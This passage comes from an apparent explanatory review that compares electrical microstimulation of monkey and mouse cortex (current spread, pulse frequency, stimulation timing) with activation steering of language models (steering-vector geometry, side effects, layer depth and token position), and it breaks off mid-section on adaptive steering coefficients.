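Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell. For disgust, fear, anger and surprise, comprehensibility stayed fairly stable up to a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then declined, while for joy and sadness it fell only slightly at the top of the range. Surprise had one of the steepest drops, so its vector clearly changed the text, but it did not make the text more surprised. An experimenter who saw no effect on surprise and raised the strength would only have made the text harder for readers to follow.

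Steering also changed readers' ratings of emotions that the experimenters did not target. Readers rated texts steered toward anger as more disgusted and sadder, and texts steered toward fear as sadder. An automatic classifier mostly gave the other emotions stable or falling scores, so the steering looked more specific in its scores than in the readers' ratings. This spillover may not be a fault of the vectors, because readers might also notice disgust in angry text written by a person. Ratings of such text would provide the missing comparison. The steering strengths mean little outside this setup, because a vector added at every layer has a larger total effect than the same vector added once.

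### What a steering vector carries along with its target

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the same intervention works on one prompt and ruins the output on another. For each prompt, they define an ideal direction d, which is the model's activation when the prompt also asks for the target concept minus its activation when it doesn't. A steering vector built from many other prompts rarely matches d exactly, so it has a part along d and a part perpendicular to it. A larger coefficient increases both. According to the hypothesis, the part along d moves the model toward fluent text that expresses the concept, while the perpendicular part can make the concept appear sooner but also moves the model away from fluent text.

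The name comes from picturing d as the axis of a cylinder and the perpendicular directions as a plane across it. Under the hypothesis, d is a sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts, whose perpendicular parts cancel. Suppose the target concept contributes (3, 2) and all other concepts together contribute (1, −2), so that d = (4, 0). The steering vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) make the same angle with d, but (2, 1) is closer in direction to the target concept's contribution and (2, −1) is closer to that of the others. Gao and colleagues predict that (2, 1) will bring out the concept at a lower coefficient than (2, −1) will. An experimenter can't know this from d alone, because contributions of (3, −2) and (1, 2) would give the same d and reverse the prediction.

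They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in a Gemma and a Llama model. As they gradually removed the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher coefficients, but the output also stayed coherent at higher coefficients. This fits the hypothesis, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector would need a higher coefficient to produce either the concept or incoherent output. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

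Gao and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts and found that similarity between the prompts' ideal directions did not predict whether the concept appeared at similar coefficients (r = −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this lack of correlation, but so would any account in which d has little to do with how easily a prompt can be steered. The result is more useful as a warning that a coefficient chosen on one prompt may be too strong for a similar-looking one.

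Even when a steering vector points exactly from one natural activation to another, the points between them can be unnatural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Activations for ordered concepts like days lie along a curve. When the experimenters moved an activation along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbors. If the seven days lay evenly on a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22 percent of the radius from the center, where no day is much closer than any other. In simulations with curved surfaces, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight-line steering moved points farther off the surface as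 strength increased. Vectors many times longer than a site's natural scale are especially likely to produce unnatural activations.

### Is there a counterpart to pulse frequency?

A counterpart to stimulation frequency in the brain would strengthen an intervention's effect on its target without adding other content or crowding out the content of the prompt. Researchers have tried changing the length of the activation vector separately from its direction, repeating the intervention, and amplifying what is already active.

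Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split steering into an angle and a length. Let r be the length of the original activation, s the concept direction and u the direction of the part of the activation that is orthogonal to s, with s and u both of length 1. The steered activation is

h′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

where γ sets how closely the activation aligns with the concept and β how long it is. Ordinary steering changes both at once, by amounts that differ from token to token. In seven models with one to 70 billion parameters, probes could read concepts such as sentiment from the direction of activations almost as well as from the full activations, but barely at all from their length.

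At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20 percent longer (β = 1.2) cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered task changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Extra length therefore makes a strong effect less damaging but hardly changes the intended effect, so length isn't a counterpart to frequency. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because after normalization the next layer receives practically the same input whatever β is. The length matters only when later layers add their updates, which change a longer vector less. Perhaps the benefit comes from limiting how strongly those layers respond to the steered activation.

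Repeating an intervention across layers or tokens looks more like a pulse train in microstimulation. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one early layer vanished after a few layers and didn't change the model's behavior, while the effect of steering at a range of layers lasted to the output. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a matched vector at each of several successive layers to keep later layers from undoing the change. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a change made at one token also had little effect on the model's internal state at the next.

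But repetition also raises the total dose. If no layer cancels it, adding v at ten layers puts a total of 10v into the residual stream, which crowds out as much other information as adding 10v once. A fair test would compare one addition of 10v with ten additions of v, holding the total constant as Katnani and Gandhi did with charge.

Amplification comes closest to driving the same neurons harder. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) adds a multiple of selected entries of the activation instead of a constant vector, so an entry x becomes x + γx. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes a version that takes the part of the activation lying along a set of directions linked to a behavior and adds a multiple of it. Neither method brings in a pattern from other prompts, and the size of the change depends on the input.

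The drawback of amplification is that it can't activate an inactive component. Doubling a value of 0 still gives 0, whereas pulses of current can make silent neurons fire. Amplification therefore suits questions about how much a model relies on something already present. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine learning practitioners a tool that could scale a component of an image-recognition model anywhere from zero to double its value. All eight used it to correct the model's errors, mostly by suppressing components, but participants also warned of ripple effects on other predictions. Scaling even a single component can affect every computation that uses it.

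An experimenter could check whether any of these methods behaves like frequency by repeating the restaurant-review test at several strengths and estimating b and c each time. As strength increases, ordinary steering should at first raise c without changing b, then lower b as the reviews make up a smaller share of the activation. A method that reached the same c with a smaller loss of b would have the effect that additional pulses had in MT.

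## How far does the effect travel from the site?

The usual explanation for why strong currents in MT lose their bias relies on the rule that the radius of direct activation grows with the square root of the current. The rule describes fairly well where a current starts nerve impulses, but some of the cells that fire as a result are millimeters away. An edit to a language model also changes computations that the experimenter did not target, but in the model the experimenter can trace every change.

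### A ball around the electrode tip

In 1968, Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma measured how much current it took to excite pyramidal tract cells, neurons that send their axons from the motor cortex toward the spinal cord. The current I needed to excite a cell rose with the square of its distance r from the electrode, or I = Kr². A given current therefore excites cells within a radius of

r = √(I/K)

where K is larger for cells that are harder to excite. Hao, Riehle and Brochier (2016), in *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex*, use a K of 1,292 microamperes per square millimeter. At 10 microamperes, the radius is √(10/1,292) = 0.088 millimeters, or 88 micrometers. At 80 microamperes, it is 249 micrometers.

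Other published figures imply larger balls. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* uses a K of 675 for electrodes on the surface of the human visual cortex. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate that a single pulse of 40 microamperes directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometers away, which implies a K of 250.

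| K (microamperes per square millimeter) | Radius at 10 microamperes | Radius at 80 microamperes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,292 | 88 micrometers | 249 micrometers |
| 675 | 122 micrometers | 344 micrometers |
| 250 | 200 micrometers | 566 micrometers |

The lowest K probably describes the most excitable cells, since it comes from an estimate of maximum distance. The choice of K still matters for judging a site. With a K of 1,292, a current of 10 microamperes activates a ball 176 micrometers across, only slightly wider than the 150 micrometers over which Newsome and colleagues checked a site's preferred direction. With a K of 250, the ball is 400 micrometers across, and most of it lies in tissue they did not check.

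### Scattered cells, excited through their axons

Testing the rule by recording from nearby neurons is difficult because the stimulation voltages swamp the neurons' tiny signals. In 2009, Histed, Bonin and Reid avoided the problem by watching the neurons through a microscope. They stained the tissue with a chemical that brightens when calcium rises inside a cell, as it does whenever a neuron fires.

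Harvard Gazette's *Neural response to electrical currents isn't localized, as previously believed* reports that even the lowest currents activated cells far from the electrode tip, some of them millimeters away, while many nearby cells stayed silent. The active cells formed a sparse pattern rather than a solid ball, and raising the current made more cells fire within that pattern.

Histed and colleagues then moved the tip by 10 micrometers, less than the width of one cell body. About as many cells fired as before, but they were entirely different ones. If the current excited every cell within 88 micrometers, nearly all the same cells would have fired, because spheres of that radius around the two positions share 91 percent of their volume. Histed and colleagues concluded that the current excites axons within a tiny sphere around the tip, and that the impulses travel back along those axons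 to cell bodies elsewhere. Histed compares the tissue to a box of unwound yo-yos. A pencil pushed into the box touches a few strings, which lead to disks scattered throughout the box, and moving the pencil slightly makes it touch different strings.

In *Stoney vs Histed*, Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues (2022) compared the two accounts in a simulated cortical column whose neurons had realistic shapes and connections. At every current they tried, most cells fired because an impulse began in the axon and traveled back to the cell body. The current never directly excited a cell body or a dendrite (a branch that receives input).

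The simulation supports part of each account. With more current, impulses began in a larger volume of tissue, as the square-root rule predicts. But the active cell bodies stayed within about the same volume, and a larger share of the cells inside it fired, as Histed and colleagues had seen. *Stoney vs Histed* therefore attributes the disagreement to what each group measured. Because the simulation models a single column, it can't show how many cells fire millimeters away.

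In the MT experiments, then, the 88 micrometers is how far from the tip a current of 10 microamperes excites axons. The neurons an experimenter records at the tip are a sample of the tissue those axons pass through, and may not be the neurons that fire.

### Excitation and inhibition beyond the site

Hao and colleagues measured the spread in two awake monkeys, using a grid of electrodes 400 micrometers apart in the motor cortex. They delivered up to 3,000 single pulses through one electrode, usually at 40 microamperes, and recorded at the others. Their value of K gives a 40-microampere current a radius of 176 micrometers, so even the nearest recording electrode was more than twice that distance away. Neurons still responded up to 4 millimeters from the stimulated electrode. As distance increased, the response weakened exponentially and its delay grew steadily. The grid was only 4 millimeters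 wide, so the effect may reach farther.

Neurons typically fired in a brief burst, followed by a longer period of inhibition in which they fired less than usual. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, found the same sequence in three macaques. Single pulses of 5 to 50 microamperes made neurons across the array fire within 12 milliseconds, and the inhibition that usually followed lasted up to 150 milliseconds. Stronger pulses were more likely to make a neuron fire and inhibited it for longer. At 200 pulses per second, a new pulse arrives every 5 milliseconds, so inhibition from one pulse could last through the next 30 pulses.

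The current also recruits neurons that inhibit others. In *Spatiotemporal recruitment of inhibition and excitation in the mammalian cortex*, Dadarlat, Sun and Stryker imaged inhibitory and excitatory neurons separately in mice. A higher current affected both kinds at greater distances, but activity spread sideways through the inhibitory neurons first. At 50 microamperes, the current affected a significantly larger share of inhibitory neurons than of excitatory ones. Stronger currents also strongly inhibited neurons farther from the tip.

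In the monkeys that Hao and colleagues studied, excitation reached farther than inhibition, which seems to conflict with the result in mice. The experiments differed in species, brain area and measurement method, so the balance between excitation and inhibition at a distance may vary. Both results suggest that increasing the current does more than strengthen the same signal.

The spread also varies from trial to trial. Dadarlat and colleagues found that the response to a given current varied with how the mouse was moving. A later version, *Activity-dependent recruitment of inhibition and excitation in the awake mammalian cortex*, reports that a neuron's response depended strongly on its activity just before stimulation.

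### How can scattered activation bias a choice?

The effects of microstimulation on behavior are orderly and depend on the electrode's position at a scale larger than 10 micrometers, even if moving the tip that far replaces all the neurons that fire. In behavioral experiments, moving an electrode by about 100 micrometers could make the difference between a large effect and none. Tehovnik, Tolias and colleagues (2006) likewise conclude in their review, *Direct and Indirect Activation of Cortical Neurons by Electrical Microstimulation*, that the spread inferred from behavior matches the range of direct activation. They attribute the wider spread seen in brain scans to signals passed on through synapses, the junctions between neurons.

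The findings can be reconciled if the monkey's choice depends on the overall balance of preferences among the active neurons, wherever they are. Suppose a current in an upward-preferring column makes 100 nearby neurons and 400 distant ones fire, and each neuron counts as one vote for its preferred direction. If 80 of the nearby neurons prefer upward motion and 20 prefer downward, they add a net 60 votes for upward. If each distant neuron is equally likely to prefer either direction, their net vote is zero on average, and typically about 20 (√400) one way or the other. The nearby neurons therefore determine the choice, despite being fewer, because most of them prefer the same direction.

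Moving the tip by 10 micrometers might replace all 500 neurons but leave the 80-to-20 split unchanged. Moving it by 100 micrometers could bring it to the edge of the column, where the split is 50 to 50 and the bias disappears. A stronger current could also remove the bias by exciting axons from a neighboring column.

This explanation requires nearby neurons to respond more often than distant ones, which fits the exponential decline that Hao and colleagues measured. It also requires the axons near the tip to belong mostly to cells with similar preferences, which neither the imaging nor the simulation tested. An experimenter could test this by moving the tip in small steps while imaging the active neurons and measuring their tuning. Many of the distant neurons may also have no effect on later stages, much as two of DeAngelis and Newsome's monkeys seemed to ignore columns with strong disparity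 tuning.

A small number of scattered neurons can be enough to affect behavior. In one experiment, mice learned to report when a flash of light made neurons fire in the part of the cortex that handles touch. They could detect a single impulse in each of about 300 neurons, or five impulses in each of about 60, for a total of about 300 impulses either way. Detecting stimulation is easier than telling which site was stimulated. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination*, a study of rats, notes that researchers still don't know how close two sites can be before their effects become indistinguishable. Stimulating nearby sites may activate many of the same neurons.

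With much larger currents, people can sometimes report the spread themselves. Cicmil and Krug describe patients who saw a second spot of light when the current at the surface of the visual cortex was far above the level needed to produce the first. The second spot appeared at the mirror-image position across the horizontal midline of the visual field. Neighboring parts of the primary visual cortex represent the upper and lower halves of the visual field, so the current may have spread from one part to the other.

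### A formula for simulated stimulation

To choose sites in their simulated cortex, Mehrer and colleagues needed a formula for how much a current changes each unit's activity. They used

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) × exp(−d/λ(I))

where d is the unit's distance from the electrode, f the number of pulses per second and γ a factor that converts pulses into extra firing. The baseline firing rate, r_base, is 30 impulses per second, and r_max caps the result at 200. The distance λ increases with the current I. Each additional λ of distance reduces the effect to 37 percent of its previous value.

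Frequency therefore determines how large the effect is at the electrode, and current determines how far it spreads. For example, if γ = 0.5 and f = 200, the change at the tip is 30 + 100 = 130. With a λ of 0.2 millimeters, the change falls to 48 at 0.2 millimeters from the tip and 18 at 0.4. If a larger current doubles λ, the change at the tip is still 130, but it is 79 at 0.2 millimeters and 48 at 0.4. Doubling the frequency instead raises the change at the tip to the cap of 200, while λ stays the same.

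The formula matches the MT experiments, in which more current weakened the bias and more pulses did not. It fits less well with *Stoney vs Histed*, where a larger current mainly raised the density of active cells within a fixed volume, which would be an increase in height in the formula. The formula also gives every unit at a given distance the same change, so it describes an average over many neurons rather than the sparse pattern that Histed and colleagues saw. As written, it predicts a change of 30 at the tip even when f is zero, so it can apply only while the current is on.

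Stimulation that spreads widely can still have a specific effect if neighboring units respond to similar things. Mehrer and colleagues simulated a current of 1,000 microamperes, 20 times what they used in monkeys, at a face-responsive site in the network. They then converted the resulting activity into a picture. In one example, a cat's tail turned into an extra face. Stimulating sites that responded less to faces did not reliably add faces.

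### Spread through connections

Neurons excited by the current signal the neurons they connect to, which can carry the effect to other brain areas. Macaques have six patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces. Moeller (2008) stimulated four of them, one at a time, while scanning the monkey's brain. Each time, some of the other face patches became strongly active. Stimulating cortex outside the patches also activated other areas, but not the face patches.

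Anatomical evidence suggests that the signals travel along dedicated connections. *Anatomical Connections of the Functionally Defined "Face Patches" in the Macaque Monkey* reports the results of injecting four face patches with a tracer that axons absorb at their endings and carry back to their cell bodies. The labeled cells showed that the patches connect strongly and specifically to one another. Each patch also received input from other visual areas, the medial temporal lobe and three structures below the cortex.

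If current in one face patch changes how a monkey judges faces, the change may arise partly in another patch. The experiment would still show that face-selective cortex matters for the judgment, but not which patch is responsible. Silencing a second patch with a drug while stimulating the first would help separate their contributions.

Pulse frequency affects the height of the response, and it may also extend a current's reach through connections between neurons. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* explains that signals arriving at a synapse in quick succession add up. A train of rapid pulses can therefore excite neurons that a single pulse would not, including some in other areas. Train length may also extend the reach, even if neither train length nor frequency changes which axons the current excites directly.

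### Tracing an added vector through a model

In a model, an experimenter can measure the spread directly by running the same prompt with and without the steering vector and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Let h be the unsteered activation that enters a layer at the steered token, F(h) the update that the layer adds, and δ the difference between the two runs. After the layer, the difference is

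δ′ = δ + [F(h + δ) − F(h)]

The first term carries the difference forward unchanged. The bracket is how much the difference changes the layer's own update. If δ is (4, 0), and steering changes the update from (1, 1) to (0, 3), then δ′ = (4, 0) + (−1, 2) = (3, 2). After one layer, the push in the original direction has shrunk by a quarter, and the activation has also moved in a direction the experimenter did not choose.

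Attention carries the effect of steering to later tokens. An attention head computes a vector from each token it can attend to and takes a weighted average of these vectors. If the steered token has a weight of 0.1 in a later token's average, the later token receives a tenth of whatever the head extracts from the added vector. The head computes these weights by comparing the tokens' activations, so steering can change the weights too. If the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the later token receives five times as much of everything the head extracts from the steered token, including content that was there before steering.

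A model with 32 layers produces 640 layer outputs for a prompt of 20 tokens. An edit to the output of layer 12 at the fifth token can affect layers 13 to 32 at tokens 5 to 20, or 20 × 16 = 320 other outputs. The remaining 319 do not change.

The size of the difference between steered and unsteered activations is a poor guide to its effect on behavior. A large difference may have little effect on later layers, while a small one can change which token a head attends to. To find out which route produced the effect, an experimenter can keep the steering vector in place, patch in the unsteered output of one head or layer, and measure how much of the change in the answer disappears.

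### When directions overlap

Steering also has unintended effects within the activation it changes, because the directions that represent different concepts overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions chosen at random in a space with n dimensions, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a typical cosine between random directions has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016.

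Adding a vector of length 1 with a coefficient of 50 moves the activation by about 50/64, or 0.8, along a typical unrelated direction. The activation moves forward along about half of these directions and backward along the rest. About one direction in 20 overlaps with the vector more than twice as much as is typical, so the activation moves by more than 1.6 along it. A model can represent concepts with directions that are only nearly at right angles, so it can have many more than 4,096 concept directions, and a single steering vector moves the activation slightly along thousands of them.

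Whether 0.8 is large depends on how much the activations at the site change when the prompt changes. That change was about 2.7 in the Qwen model that Shih and colleagues steered with a vector of length 211. If the model's activations have 3,584 entries, as those of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen do, the vector moved them by about 3.5 along a typical unrelated direction. This side effect on a single direction would be larger than the whole change from a different prompt.

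Small movements can cancel in a later computation, as the distant neurons' contributions do. If a computation adds up the activation along 100 unrelated directions and each moves by 0.8, the total changes by about 8 when the signs are random and by 80 when they all agree. Overlap is therefore most harmful where a later layer combines directions that the steering vector happens to push the same way.

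Related concepts are a greater concern, because their directions are not random. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, steering along one with a coefficient of 50 also moves the activation by 15 along the other. This overlap might explain the spillover between emotions in the experiment by Diallo and colleagues. A first test would be to compare the cosines between the emotion vectors with the changes in readers' ratings.

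Overlap may also help explain why steering made every model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested worse at predicting ordinary text, an ability unrelated to the target concept. Each unintended movement is proportional to α. If a small movement in either direction does damage proportional to its square, the total damage grows with α², as their theory predicts. Movements with opposite signs can cancel each other's effect on a single answer, but the damage they do to prediction across many texts tends to add up.

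An experimenter who knows which directions to protect can remove the overlap before steering. If u is a protected direction of length 1, the adjusted vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

where v · u is the amount of v that lies along u. Protecting 100 unrelated directions in this way would shorten a typical vector by only about 1 percent in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Protecting a closely related one could remove much of the intended effect. The adjustment also holds only at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector, since any later layer can turn the remaining push into movement along u.

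## When must the intervention arrive?

In the MT experiments, the current ran for as long as the dots were visible, so nobody could tell which part of that second or two mattered. Experimenters can find the part that matters by shortening the pulse train and delivering it at different moments, while keeping the electrode, current and task the same. A current that strongly biases a monkey's choice at one moment may have no effect at the same site 50 milliseconds earlier.

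### Three windows at face-selective sites

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a noisy image showed a face. The image appeared for 54 milliseconds, and the monkey then answered by looking at one of two targets. It received juice for correct answers and, when the image was pure noise, at random half of the time. The visual signal x ran from −100 (a clear image of something other than a face) through 0 (pure noise) to +100 (a clear face).

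Before stimulating, the experimenters recorded at several depths in IT and then moved the electrode's tip back to the middle of that range. They used d′, the same measure that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers in a model, to measure how well the neurons distinguished faces from other images. Of the 86 sites they stimulated, 31 had a d′ above 1 and counted as face-selective.

On each trial, the electrode either stayed silent or delivered 50 microamperes for 50 milliseconds, which is about ten pulses. The current came 0 to 50, 50 to 100 or 100 to 150 milliseconds after the image appeared. IT neurons don't normally respond to an image within the first 50 milliseconds, so the first window served as a test of current that arrives too early. Afraz and colleagues mixed the four conditions at random and fitted one logistic formula with a separate constant for each window:

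P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx + c₁S₁ + c₂S₂ + c₃S₃)))

P is the probability of a "face" answer, and each S is 1 if the current came in that window and 0 otherwise. The equivalent evidence for a window is its c divided by b. If b were 0.05 and the three c values were 0.1, 1.0 and 0.7, the current would have the same effect as raising the visual signal by 2, 20 and 14 points in the three windows, respectively.

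The current significantly shifted choices toward "face" in at least one window at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, or 61 percent. It did so at only one other site, whose d′ of 0.94 was just below the cutoff, and it never significantly shifted choices away from "face". Each site had three chances to show an effect, so the 61 percent isn't directly comparable with the 48 percent that Newsome and colleagues found in MT. But false positives can't explain the result, because at a threshold of 5 percent, the 165 tests at nonselective sites should produce about eight false positives, and only one of those sites showed any effect.

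The table shows how the size of the shift correlated with three other quantities. All the correlations are statistically significant except those in the first row.

| Window after image onset | Face selectivity of the site | Average selectivity of neighboring sites | Juice the monkey lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 ms | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 50–100 ms | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 100–150 ms | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

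A site's selectivity accounted for 2 percent of the variation in shifts in the first window, 41 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third. The difference between the two later windows could be due to chance. The current had an effect in both of them at one site, but only from 50 to 100 milliseconds at another. The last column shows that the monkeys earned less juice when the shifts were larger, so they had no incentive to follow the current.

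The effect was also larger where sites up to 500 micrometers away along the electrode's track were face-selective too. A current of 50 microamperes excites axons within about 200 micrometers, according to the square-root rule with the value of K that Hao and colleagues use. If the face-selective cluster is small, that current also reaches neurons with other preferences.

The two effective windows fell almost entirely after the image had left the screen. An experimenter who followed the MT procedure and stimulated only while the image was visible would have missed most of the effect. The current has to coincide with the site's response to the stimulus, which comes after a delay that the experimenter can measure by recording.

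The early current presumably made the same neurons fire, yet it had little effect. The extra activity may have faded before the image's own signal arrived, or later stages may not yet have been using input from IT. Inhibition could also explain the result. Yun and colleagues found that neurons can fire less than usual for up to 150 milliseconds after a pulse, so an early current might have weakened the response to the face that followed. But that should have pushed choices toward "non-face", and no site showed a significant shift in that direction.

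### A gate beyond the stimulated site

*Temporal gating of neural signals during performance of a visual discrimination task* (Seidemann, Zohary and Newsome, 1998) had already reported evidence from MT that later stages control when a signal affects a decision. The experimenters stimulated direction columns at different times within a trial while monkeys performed a motion-direction task that included a delay. The effect on the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the timing of the stimulation.

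They describe the result as a gate on the flow of signals. The gate opens when the visual stimulus appears and closes after it disappears, usually more slowly than it opened. It helps an animal that has to remember what it saw, because it keeps activity before and after the stimulus from interfering with the decision.

Seidemann and colleagues conclude that the gating happens mainly downstream of MT. An experimenter who records only at the stimulated site therefore can't tell whether the signal there influences the choice, because the neurons may fire just as strongly either way.

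Training could change how effective the gate was. Stimulation at a given moment may therefore work in one monkey but fail in another that learned the task on a different schedule. Similarly, training changed which brain areas monkeys relied on to judge depth and motion.

### Different moments for different sites

In a task with two stimuli, timing also determines which of them the current affects. In 2017, Moeller, Tsao and colleagues showed monkeys two faces in turn and had them report whether the faces were the same. They stimulated a face patch during the first face, the second, both or neither, so the current could act on what the monkey had to remember, what it compared with that memory, or both. They delayed the current by 75 milliseconds because signals take time to reach that part of the brain. The current affected accuracy differently for identical and different pairs, and its effect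 did not measurably depend on which of 32 faces came second.

The right moment to intervene can also differ between sites in a single task. *Zygomaticus activation through facial neuromuscular electrical stimulation (fNMES) induces happiness perception* describes an experiment in which people judged the emotion on a face while magnetic pulses through the skull disrupted part of the brain. The experimenters tested seven time windows between 20 and 290 milliseconds after the face appeared. Disrupting the right occipital face area, a region of visual cortex, reduced accuracy only when the pulses came between 60 and 100 milliseconds, while disrupting the right somatosensory cortex reduced it only between 100 and 170 milliseconds. Testing both areas only at 80 milliseconds would have shown no role for the somatosensory cortex.

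Long trains of stimulation avoid the risk of missing the moment when a site matters, but they can't identify that moment. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a clinical procedure in which patients looked at real faces while a current of 3 to 8 milliamperes ran for one to three seconds, without being synchronized to the appearance of a face. Such a test can show that a site matters for seeing faces, but the current covers every stage of the response.

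### The depth at which a token stops mattering

In a language model, "when" can refer to depth or to position in the text. Depth matters because later tokens get information from an earlier token at particular layers, and an edit to the earlier token after those layers comes too late to change that information.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at different layers of LLaVA-Next, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. A separate network converts the picture into vectors, which enter the language model as image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues built steering vectors for 50 random pairs of object classes and added them at every image token. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm toward "pizza", the model described a picnic, still outdoors. Steering of the same strength had less effect at deeper layers.

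They suspected that the model no longer used the image tokens at those depths, so they set the activations of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in the early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 of 32 it had a negligible effect on their coherence. Yet probes trained on the image tokens at layers throughout the model could identify which of 1,000 classes the picture belonged to.

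These results are consistent because an edit to an image token can affect the answer only if an attention head in a later layer copies something from that token. Suppose heads at layers 5, 8 and 11 copy 20, 50 and 30 percent of the information the model takes from the picture. Editing the image tokens after layer 4 can then change all of that information, editing them after layer 6 can change 80 percent, and editing them after layer 9 can change 30 percent. Editing them after layer 12 does not change the answer, although a probe can still identify the picture there.

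The exact depth in LLaVA-Next is less certain than the pattern, because Rajaram and colleagues measured the effect of zeroing by how coherent the text was. A model could coherently describe the wrong object, so heads above layer 12 might still copy details that affect accuracy but not coherence. Replacing the image tokens with those from another picture, and checking which picture the model describes, would give a better estimate. It would also avoid activations of zero, which the model never produces on its own.

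An edit to the last token of the prompt has no such deadline. It can have an effect even at the last layer, because the model computes the first word of its answer directly from that token's final vector. Causal tracing suggests a similar transfer in text, from the last token of the subject in the middle layers to the last token of the prompt in the late layers.

### Which tokens can take a strong push?

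The position in the text where steering is applied determines how strong it can be before it corrupts the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues tested four common choices of position in a Gemma model with two billion parameters and a Llama 2 model with seven billion. For each choice, they found the smallest steering coefficient that corrupted most outputs and used it as the upper limit in their experiments.

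| Steered tokens | Limit in Gemma | Limit in Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, prompt and output | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

A coefficient that works for one choice of tokens can therefore fail for another. If an experimenter finds that a coefficient of 3 works when steering all prompt tokens, the same coefficient may have too weak an effect to notice when applied to the last prompt token alone, and the experimenter might mistakenly blame the position rather than the strength.

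The number of tokens that receive the vector does not explain the limit, as the last row shows. The models wrote up to 32 tokens per answer, and steering all of them allowed the same coefficient as steering one prompt token. Steering 32 output tokens with a coefficient of 50 adds 1,600 times the vector in total. Steering a 20-token prompt with a coefficient of 5 adds only 100 times the vector, yet it already corrupts most answers.

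The information that the vector displaces is probably more important. The prompt tokens contain the question, and a strong push at all of them leaves the model no unaltered copy of it. When the experimenter steers only the output, the prompt's activations stay intact and attention heads can still use them. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt and steering only those. If the explanation is right, the limit should be much higher for the irrelevant sentences than for the same number of tokens in the question.

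The limits are rough because Gao and colleagues chose them by trial, and because answers of at most 32 tokens may end before a slower breakdown begins. The limits also show only when the text fails, not how well it expresses the target concept before that.

### Can one well-timed token replace continuous steering?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered models for a short span that began at the last token of the prompt, then let them continue unsteered. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks, including refusing harmful requests and writing politely. Steering one or five tokens often retained much of the effect of steering throughout the answer and did less damage to the models' scores on general knowledge or mathematics. In one case, a model given the steering vector at a single token began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

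A stronger push at one token can partly make up for the missing ones. Suppose an attention head gives weight aᵢ to each steered token i, and continuous steering uses a coefficient of λ. Zhu and Zhu show that steering only token j has nearly the same effect on that head's output if its coefficient is

β = λ × (sum of aᵢ over all the steered tokens)/aⱼ

If the attention weights on three steered tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and λ is 1, steering only the third token requires a coefficient of 0.4/0.2 = 2 to match steering all three. If 128 tokens have equal weights and λ is 0.1, steering only one of them requires a coefficient of 12.8. The match is exact when steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the predicted coefficient reproduced the effect of continuous steering on attention outputs more closely than any other strength tested.

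The formula applies to one head at one later token. Another head, or the same head a few words later, may distribute its attention differently and need a different β, so no single coefficient can reproduce continuous steering at every head and token. This may be an advantage, because an exact copy would also reproduce the damage that continuous steering causes.

The effect can last well beyond the steered span. In two of the tasks, the models solved mathematics problems and had to present the final answer either in a box or as plain text. Early steering still influenced the format after all the reasoning in between. Zhu and Zhu point out that the steered activations may continue to affect later tokens through attention, or that the first words may set a course that the model follows as it continues from its own text.

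An experimenter could separate these routes because a model's text and activations can be set independently. One run would keep the steered opening, such as "Sorry", but recompute all activations without the vector. Another would keep the steered activation at the last prompt token but force the opening the unsteered model would have written. If the refusal persists only in the first run, the vector acts through the text.

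These experiments vary how long steering lasts but always start it at the end of the prompt. They show that this is a good time to start, but not that it is better than others. An experiment matching the three windows in IT would steer for a fixed number of tokens, starting at the last prompt token, ten tokens into the answer, or fifty tokens into the answer.

### Letting the activation set the timing

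Experimenters don't have to fix the moments in advance. Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction to be sycophantic changed a Llama model's activations strongly at some tokens of the answer and hardly at all at others. Steering with a constant coefficient doesn't reproduce that pattern. They therefore trained a function that sets the coefficient from each token's own activation h:

coefficient = α × max(0, w · h + k)

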